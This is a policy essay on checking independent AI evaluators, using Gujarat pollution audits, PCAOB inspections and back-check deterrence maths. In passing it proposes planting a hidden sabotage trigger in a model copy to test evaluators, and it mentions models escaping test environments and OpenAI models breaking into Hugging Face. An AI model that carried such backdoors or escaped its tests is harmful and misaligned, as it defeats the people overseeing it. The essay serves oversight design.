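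Suppose an evaluator passes Heron, the invented model with the leaky filter. A public agency repeats some of the evaluator's tests, and the legislature's auditors check that the agency repeated them. If the agency hides a bad result, the evaluator can report it to the legislature.

Such a loop works only if each guardian can see what the one it watches is doing and would lose more by ignoring a fault than by reporting it. Someone with legal power also has to act on the report. Finally, the guardians mustn't gain by covering for one another, which is hard to ensure in a small field. If two evaluators know they will review each other's work every year, each can go easy on the other and expect the same in return. Assigning reviewers at random makes that bargain harder, because no evaluator knows who will review its next report.

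### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested several of these ideas on real auditors. The researchers worked for two years with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India.

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's dirtier plants had needed a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and take measurements. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Yet many auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000.

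The sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no control over the fee.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. The auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
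- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. The auditors had put only 7% of these plants above the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant, while the colleges put 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

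Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting better firms.

About six months after the last audits, the treated plants also polluted less than the control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants, so managers had good reason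 to fear an honest report.

Every treated plant got random assignment of auditors, pooled pay, back-checks and accuracy bonuses together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers had too few plants to test each measure alone. Weaker evidence suggests that the bonuses helped, since reported pollution in the treated group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. The researchers also argue that the measures depend on one another. Back-checks alone, for instance, would leave an auditor with a reason to please the plant that might rehire it. An AI law that copied only the random assignment might not produce the same results.

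Gujarat's regulator approved permanent reforms in 2012, with random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks, but did not introduce them until January 2015, according to the research funder 3ie (2019).

### When honesty pays

Suppose an evaluator finds that the filter on Heron, an AI model developed by Northmere, lets through some material it should block. If the evaluator passes Heron anyway, Northmere will give it follow-up work worth $200,000. The government rechecks a random 20% of evaluations and fines any evaluator whose report the recheck contradicts.

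If the back-check is always right, an evaluator that lies has a 20% chance of paying the fine. To make lying unprofitable on average, the fine has to exceed $1 million, which is five times the $200,000 gain from lying.

Officials can measure the smoke from a chimney twice and expect similar answers, but they can't expect this of many findings about AI. Suppose that half the time the second team also fails to find the leak, through lack of skill or time. A lying evaluator's chance of being fined then falls to 10%, and the fine has to exceed $2 million to deter lying. If the second team also wrongly contradicts honest evaluators in 10% of back-checks, an honest evaluator has a 2% chance of being fined. Honesty then reduces the chance of a fine by only eight percentage points, so the fine has to exceed $2.5 million.

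Let G be the gain from lying, p the chance of a back-check, d the chance that a back-check exposes a false report, and f the chance that it contradicts a true one. Reporting honestly is the better choice when the penalty exceeds G ÷ (p × (d − f)).

| Quality of the back-check | Fine must exceed, with 20% of reports back-checked | Fine must exceed, with all reports back-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | $1 million | $200,000 |
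| Exposes half of false reports | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Exposes half of false reports, contradicts 10% of true ones | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Exposes 30% of false reports, contradicts 20% of true ones | $10 million | $2 million |

If the back-check contradicts true reports as often as false ones, no fine is large enough to deter false reports. High fines also penalize honest evaluators. With the $10 million fine in the last row, an honest evaluator would expect to lose $400,000 on every evaluation (0.2 × 0.2 × $10 million), and few would stay in the business. A small non-profit couldn't pay such a fine, so the main deterrent might have to be the threat of losing its licence.

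Rewarding agreement could also encourage AI evaluators to guess what the second team believes, for example about whether a model might deceive its developer. The two teams might then agree because they share a popular opinion. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor who wanted to match the back-check did best by measuring the pollution properly.

When agencies recheck an evaluator's work, they should concentrate on findings that another team can repeat, such as how many hours a filter withstood attack or how often a model escaped its test environment. This would require the evaluator to keep its logs and the developer to keep the exact version of the model that was tested.

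For other findings, an agency could create a case where it already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a scheme by the economist David Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An agency could have Northmere train a hidden flaw into a copy of Heron, such as sabotaging code whenever a certain phrase appears, and give the copy to the evaluator. An evaluator that repeatedly misses planted flaws probably misses real ones too. Finding the planted flaws is weaker evidence that an evaluator would find real ones, because a flaw that someone designed may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

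Random sampling is also less useful when there are few models. With a 20% back-check rate, an evaluator that reviews four models a year has a 41% chance (0.8^4) of having none of its reviews back-checked that year. But with so few models, it is affordable to back-check every review. With 20 releases a year, two more testing teams of the kind costed earlier could repeat every review for $8.4 million. Back-checks can happen after release, so the teams could spread them evenly over the year.

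### The board that inspects accountants

The United States has a permanent body that checks auditors' work, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created after the Enron scandal. Its inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits. They inspect firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years, and the board must publish a report on each inspection.

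The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. It reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits and found three deficient. The following rates are for the four largest firms combined (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) and, for the latest year, Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

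| Inspection year | Deficient audits at the Big Four |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Brokerage audits were worse, with faults in 66% of those inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

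George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in a single year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the odds of the overall drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Based on the earlier trend, he would have expected a rate of 14% to 17%.

Kramer suspects that the PCAOB, which employs the inspectors, has become more lenient. By the time the board approved the Big Four's 2025 reports, between May and July 2026, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members. It had also cut the board's budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (Parker Poe, 2026, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members*). EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5%,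 the steepest drop among the Big Four.

Firms see a draft of their inspection report and can ask the board to change it, and the law keeps that exchange secret. Kramer thinks the board may have removed some of its inspectors' findings, but he admits that he is speculating. He doesn't claim that Logothetis had any part in EY's report, and notes that if EY challenged the findings, ethics rules may have required Logothetis to stay out of the matter. Kramer would like the board to confirm that Logothetis did so.

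There is also some evidence that the audits really improved. Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) calls the results "meaningful progress", though the centre represents the audit profession. Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) reports that in October, board staff found better audits across a broad range of firms. The 8% rate is also less extraordinary when compared with 12% in 2020 rather than 26% in 2023. However, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a 2025 survey of audit regulators around the world found slightly more faulty audits than the year before.

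The fall is too abrupt to accept without an explanation, but outsiders can't tell what caused it. A deficiency rate depends on both how strict the inspectors are and how good the auditors are, and only the secret drafts would show which one changed. Kramer believes that Congress could obtain them, and suggested in September, two months before Democrats won Congress, that a change of party control might revive its interest.

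In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. Logothetis has since set out plans to revamp the inspections, according to *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026).

An equivalent board for AI evaluators should publish how many draft findings it drops and why, and have a second body repeat a few of its inspections. It would also need money; even after the cuts, the accounting board's budget is 36 times CAISI's appropriation.

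### Accreditation, rating and random assignment

Six developers have promised under the White House accord to hire auditors, but those auditors don't need a licence, and no board will inspect their work. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to change this. Auditors would have to meet minimum standards to be accredited. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would act as a neutral go-between in assigning their auditors.

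Like the Gujarat reforms, this arrangement prevents the client from choosing its auditor. Its weakness is that joining is voluntary, and a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out. The government could make joining a condition of federal contracts, but a legal duty to join would be more reliable.

The clearinghouse's officials would need watching too. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, favour supervised private auditors partly because *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened the independence of federal agencies. But if the president can dismiss the head of the clearinghouse, he can press for a lenient auditor for one company and a hostile one for another. A public lottery among the accredited auditors would leave officials less room to choose auditors this way.

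Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the "rigor of public reasoning", and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, and might have to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. Rating the reasoning is useful because readers can see whether a conclusion follows from the tests. But a well-argued report can still be wrong, and evaluators might put more effort into the writing than into the testing. It would be harder for them to inflate a record of finding deliberately planted flaws and passing repeat checks of their tests.

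Random assignment is less effective when the pool of evaluators is small. If only six qualify and conflicts of interest rule out two for Northmere, the company knows that one of the other four will examine Heron, and it can try to stay on good terms with all four. Random assignment is still better than letting Northmere choose, because the company can't pick the most lenient evaluator.

Strict accreditation would further reduce the number of evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund, run by an independent non-profit, whose assessors would need good internal security and a record of attacking models to find their weaknesses. Security is essential because a thief could steal a model from a careless evaluator. Requiring a long record could leave the work to existing firms, much as credit ratings stayed with a few recognised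 agencies. A practical exam on models with planted flaws would let new firms show their skill without a long record.

Accreditation can also give customers false confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, if an accredited firm examined only Heron's defences against theft, Northmere could still advertise an "independent assessment" to customers worried about biological weapons.

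### The evaluators' friends and funders

In September 2026 the choice of evaluators became a political dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers. Critics also objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members worry about an AI catastrophe.

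Much of the criticism was about people at METR, which investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and CAISI. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judging its models.

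The critics worry that friendship with a developer might make an evaluator too lenient, and that a prior belief that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe might make one too alarmed. METR's funding policy addresses the most obvious incentive to be lenient, and the timing of Christiano's appointment answers part of the complaint about him. Neither addresses personal loyalties in general. Evaluators should disclose close family ties and job discussions with a developer, and stay out of cases that involve those ties or discussions.

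Beliefs are harder to regulate. An agency that excluded everyone who worried about catastrophe would lose many people who have spent years looking for dangerous behaviour in models. It would do better to pair evaluators with different outlooks, such as METR and the defence contractor Booz Allen, and publish both reports. Booz Allen has commercial interests, since it evaluates AI systems for clients, but its biases are probably different from METR's. If both organisations could get past Heron's filter, their politics would hardly matter.

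The audit industry also wants a say in the rules. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, has called for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary tagged with the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. That is true, and established firms would also want legislators to believe it. A qualification rule protects the public if it requires auditors to pass a test, but it mostly protects existing firms if it requires a credential only they hold.

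### What each check can catch

Accreditation and assignment work on evaluators. Other checks can also expose mistakes by the agency that supervises them, and secrecy limits each one differently.

| Check | Error it can catch | What secrecy can block |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An evaluator without the skills or independence for the job | Knowledge of private payments and job offers |
| Random assignment | A developer picking a lenient evaluator | Knowledge of promises of later work |
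| Rating | Careless work over many reports | Outside scrutiny of the reports behind a rating |
| Another country's institute | A flaw the first tester missed or hid | Access to the model or to classified methods |
| Courts | An official acting without legal power or evidence | A company's reply to evidence it can't see |
| Legislative auditors | An agency skipping tests or burying results | Access to intelligence files |
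| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Disclosure of classified or contractually protected facts |
| Publication | Weak reasoning and exaggerated conclusions | Scrutiny of whatever officials redact |

A second country's institute is most useful as a check if it works separately. Suppose the American and British testers each miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they run the same tests and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30%. The two institutes have often tested models jointly, which saves effort and lets them share skills. To check each other, they should sometimes test separately and exchange results only after both have written down their conclusions.

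Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Competitors would have a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to copy what they saw. Curi reports that some people think the idea is unlikely because the competition is so fierce. NIST's new programme for evaluating models on hidden datasets may provide a cheaper second opinion (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

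If an agency wrongly lets a dangerous model through, the courts may not get involved until the model hurts someone. Victims might then sue the evaluator as well as the company, and the US Commerce Department agency NTIA has suggested that independent evaluation may depend partly on auditors' exposure to liability. Lawsuits can also force companies and evaluators to disclose documents they would never have published. Unlimited liability would drive small evaluators out of the market, though, so a law might make evaluators liable for careless or dishonest work but not for every danger they failed to foresee.

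Legislative auditors, such as those at the Government Accountability Office, can check an agency's work without judging whether a model is safe. They can compare the list of models the agency received with the tests it ran, and its scientists' drafts with the findings it released. That would catch an official who tested a friendly company's model lightly or removed an awkward result. American intelligence agencies have a long history of resisting such audits, so Congress would need to guarantee auditors access to the NSA's decisions about which AI models count as dangerous.

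Insiders may be the only people who know that someone changed a report. Anthropic's framework would require developers to give employees and contractors an anonymous way to raise concerns, and would forbid retaliation. It doesn't clearly protect an evaluator's employee whose manager softens a finding to keep a client. Legislators should extend the protection to evaluators' staff and government testers, and name an official or committee with security clearance to receive classified complaints.

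Publication lets people with no official role find mistakes, as Kramer did with the accounting board's figures. Where details have to stay secret, a reviewer with security clearance from outside the agency can check whether each redaction is justified. The agency can also publish a register of every model it has tested, with the exact version, the dates, the evaluator and the number of findings withheld. The register would let outsiders notice a missing test while giving attackers almost nothing to use.
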